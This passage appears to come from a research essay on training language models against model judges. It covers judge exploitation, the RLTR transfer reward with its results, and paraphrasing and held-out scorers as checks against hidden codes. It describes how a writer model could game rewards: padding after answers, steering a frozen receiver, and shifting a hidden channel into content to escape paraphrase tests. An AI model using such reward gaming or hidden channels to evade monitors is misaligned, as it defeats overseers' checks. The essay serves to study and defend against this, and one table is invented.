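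On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing while the panel's leveled off. The 10% and the 65% measure different things, but they suggest that a judge's error rate on ordinary answers poorly predicts what training will exploit.

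A more accurate judge helped a great deal. When GPT-OSS-120B set the reward, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new medical credits, and that share did not trend upward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that every model trained against a small judge eventually scored very high with that judge, while a larger judge's scores for the same models declined.

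### Rewarding reasoning that another model can finish

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, made transfer to a second model part of the reward. They call the method RLTR, for Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward, and published it in February 2026. The writer solves a mathematics problem in full. A program cuts the solution off at a random point and gives the problem and the opening part to a second model, the receiver, which finishes it. The reward is

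R = a R_answer + R_format + t R_transfer.

R_answer is 1 if the writer's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, R_transfer scores the receiver's answer the same way, and R_format rewards the required layout. In the main experiment, a is 0.1 and t is 1. Ignoring the format term, a solution with a wrong final answer still earns 1 if the receiver continues it to the right answer, while a correct solution earns only 0.1 if the receiver gets the answer wrong. The receiver sees the first 30% to 90% of the solution, with the fraction chosen uniformly at random, and continues it once.

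RLTR rewards a correct answer, not likelihood. Averaged over many continuations, R_transfer is the probability that the receiver answers correctly, so it resembles a likelihood reward without the logarithm. But the receiver can reason before it answers, and only its final answer has to match. Because RLTR scores each opening with a single continuation, the reward is noisy. If the receiver finishes an opening correctly 60% of the time, R_transfer is zero the other 40%.

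The writer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the receiver was a frozen Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues trained the writer on 3,000 of the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. For comparison, they also trained the same writer on the answer and format rewards alone. The table shows the accuracy of single solutions and of a majority vote, which takes the most common answer among 64 solutions. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote uses 16 solutions.

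| Test | Single: untrained | Single: answer reward | Single: RLTR | Vote: untrained | Vote: answer reward | Vote: RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| GPQA | 32.4% | 33.0% | 34.8% | 35.2% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

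RLTR led in every comparison, though some of the leads are small. In the vote, its lead over the answer reward is less than one problem on AIME, which has 30 problems, and a little over two on AMC, which has 40. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.6 points on MATH-500 for a vote of 64, but its results show 3.6 points for a vote of 16 and 2.0 for a vote of 64.

The clearest benefit is speed. RLTR reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 steps, while training on the answer reward took 100 steps, and each RLTR step needed only about 7% more computation. The results were mixed with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and a smaller Llama as the receiver. RLTR scored higher in the vote (63.4% to 59.8%) but lower on single solutions (45.0% to 50.0%).

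#### Changing the weights and the receiver

Lee and colleagues also varied the weights. With a at 1 and t at 0.1, the vote of 64 on MATH-500 fell to 81.2%, no better than with the answer reward alone. With both weights at 1, it was 82.0%, so the gain appeared only when the transfer reward had the larger weight.

They then trained new writers with other receivers.

| Receiver during training | Single solutions | Vote of 64 |
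|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| None (answer reward only) | 76.2% | 82.2% |

The advantage disappeared when the receiver came from a different family than the writer. Llama may be worse at these problems and so give a less useful signal; even the larger Llama 3.1 8B solved only 24.8% of MATH-500 before training. Alternatively, a Qwen writer may learn more easily to help another Qwen model, which would be more worrying for a check on private conventions. Training with an unrelated receiver that matched Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics would help distinguish these explanations.

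None of these experiments tests a trained writer's text on a receiver unseen in training. Lee and colleagues measured how well reasoning transferred using Qwen2.5-3B, the same model that had set the reward. RLTR's openings led this receiver to the right answer more often than the other writers' openings did, at every cutoff from 10% to 90%. This shows that the training achieved its goal, but not that other models would benefit equally. The writer's own accuracy also rose, so it probably learned better mathematics and not only how to prompt one receiver.

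However, Qwen2.5-3B was a true held-out reader for the writer trained on the answer reward alone. Late in training, that writer's openings became less useful to Qwen2.5-3B, although the writer's own accuracy held steady. So text can become harder for another model to use even when the reward doesn't depend on how any model reads it.

#### Answers before the cut

A receiver may succeed because the opening already contains the answer. The cut depends on the solution's total length, so a writer could make this more likely by adding text after the answer. If the writer states the answer after 400 tokens and stops at 500, the receiver sees it only when the cut keeps more than 80% of the solution, which happens one time in six. If the writer continues to 800 tokens, the answer comes halfway through and the receiver sees it two times in three. This padding might not look odd, because checking one's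 work after stating an answer is ordinary.

Cheng and colleagues found that readers relied less on stated answers when they could continue reasoning, as RLTR's receiver can, which is somewhat reassuring. On logic puzzles, these readers had seen an average of 38% of the answer's parts when they first got a puzzle right, less than half the share seen by readers that had to answer at once. But the writers in that study weren't trained to help a reader. An easy test would be to remove stated answers from RLTR's openings and measure the receiver's success again.

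Even with a frozen receiver, the writer can learn which phrases happen to steer it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a stricter method called incremental steering, which nobody had yet tried. The writer hands over to a frozen model at a random point, and training adjusts only the last step before the handover. This should make it harder to learn a message spread over many steps. RLTR, by contrast, gives a single reward to the whole solution.

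### Paraphrasing explanations before they are scored

A similar proposal would add several paraphrasers to natural language autoencoders, which describe activations. The paraphrasers, built on models unrelated to the writer, would reword each description before the scorer reads it. Anthropic's rewording tests found little sign of a surface code, but further training could still produce one, especially because the writer and the scorer start as copies of the same model. Rewording every description would usually remove a code based on an odd adjective or a particular word order before it reached the scorer, so the code would earn little reward. Rewording should also take little compute compared with training two large models.

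The *Roadmap* gives another reason to do this. If a writer drifts into a private dialect, a paraphraser that can't interpret it will lose the content and the reward will fall, which pushes the writer back towards language other models can interpret. Developers could also train the paraphraser for this job, as *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* did by rewarding rewrites after which a reader suspected of knowing a code did no better than a reader that didn't know it.

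Picking one paraphraser at random preserves more of the reward for honest text than applying several in turn, but it can leave some reward for a surface code. Suppose a plain claim and a surface code would each add 0.10 to the lift if the scorer were given the original text. The claim keeps 90% of its value under each of three paraphrasers, while the code keeps 50% under the first, 10% under the second and nothing under the third. If training picks one paraphraser at random each time, the claim adds 0.09 on average and the code adds 0.02. If each text goes through all three in turn, and the retained fractions multiply, the claim adds about 0.07 and the code adds nothing.

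#### The cost to exact wording

Descriptions of activations often depend on exact words. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites earlier work in which removing the final paragraph of a description, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affected it. One test passage broke off mid-word at "exer", and the description quoted that fragment. A paraphraser would quite likely change it to "exercise" or drop it, losing one of the few correct details.

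One remedy is to have a program copy the quoted last token unchanged whenever it matches the passage. A correct quotation leaves the writer no choice of words, so there is little room to hide a code in it. Equation forecasts are harder to protect this way, because useful notation appears throughout them and the program can't use the true ending to decide what to protect.

#### Codes that remain rewarded

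Paraphrasing during training does not lower the reward for a semantic code relative to honest content. In the example above, a code that depends on which claims the writer includes would keep 90% of its value. It was worth the same as the surface code before paraphrasing, but with a random paraphraser it is worth four and a half times as much. Training could therefore move a hidden channel from the wording into the content, where a later paraphrase test could no longer find it. Training would also still reward false claims that help the scorer.

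Writers may also adapt to the paraphrasers. In September 2026, Dineen and colleagues reported that agents learned to communicate through a paraphraser that was present from the start, although rewriting disrupted channels that were already established. The *Roadmap* suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If performance doesn't drop, the model probably wasn't relying on a code that this paraphraser can disrupt. If training without one does produce a code, the *Roadmap* suggests instead training with one paraphraser and using a very different one afterwards.

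### Dividing three paraphrasers and three scorers

Suppose a developer is training a Qwen model to write prose forecasts and has three paraphrasers and three scorers. The developer can use two of each in training and hold back the third.

Paraphrasers A and B, based on a GPT model and a Gemini model, reword each sentence. Paraphraser C, based on a Claude model, translates the text into French and back. C is the one to hold back because it differs from A and B in both model and method. The training scorers are Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the held-out scorer is Kimi K2.6, which has no known relation to either. Pairing each paraphraser with each scorer gives nine combinations.

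| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser A | Training | Training | Test: new scorer |
| Paraphraser B | Training | Training | Test: new scorer |
| Paraphraser C | Test: new paraphraser | Test: new paraphraser | Test: both new |

Each forecast gets one of the four training combinations at random. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of a judge's known flaws a model will exploit when trained against that judge. Similar screening would help decide which scorers are safe enough to train on.

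The division also has to cover the scoring prompt. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger judge in training, judges given the scoring criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. The criteria had rewarded completeness, while accuracy and concision declined. A held-out scorer that uses the training prompt could share that prompt's weaknesses, so Kimi K2.6 should also score some forecasts with a different prompt.

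After training, the developer scores forecasts for new targets from both the trained model and the same model before training, under all nine combinations. These invented results are average lifts in nats per token.

| Combination | Untrained writer | Trained writer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| New paraphraser | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| New scorer | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
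| Both new | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Paraphraser C hardly changes the lead, so there is little sign that the writer has adapted to paraphrasers A and B. Scoring with Kimi K2.6 cuts the lead from 0.12 to 0.05. All of that 0.07 drop is unexplained if ordinary text loses a fixed amount of its lift, and 0.05 of it is unexplained if ordinary text loses a fixed share. Either way, the writer has probably learned something that works on the two training scorers and survives rewording. If the lead had dropped sharply only under C, the likely cause would be a surface code suited to A and B.

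Keeping a model out of training doesn't guarantee that it will remain a good test. In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, Aether Research found that training against one monitor sometimes weakened others kept out of training. They suggest consulting held-out checks a few times during a run, since the failures they saw developed gradually. But a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on those checks is selecting for them too. It is safer to decide in advance which result would stop the run.

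A signal from the model in training could make some of these consultations unnecessary. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then computed how much less probable those answers became without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. This measure tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. A developer training a model to write prose forecasts could try the same method, with written guidance on good forecasting as the criteria.

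If the developer changes the training method because of the test, C and Kimi K2.6 have influenced the next writer and are no longer fully held out. To test on all three pairs, the developer can settle on the method first and then train three writers. The first run holds back A and Qwen3-8B, the second B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the third C and Kimi K2.6. Each writer is tested only on the pair left out of its training. If the writer is a Qwen model, the first run is the weakest test, because Qwen3-8B may share the writer's conventions. This triples the amount of training, but a lead that appears in all three runs is unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of test models.
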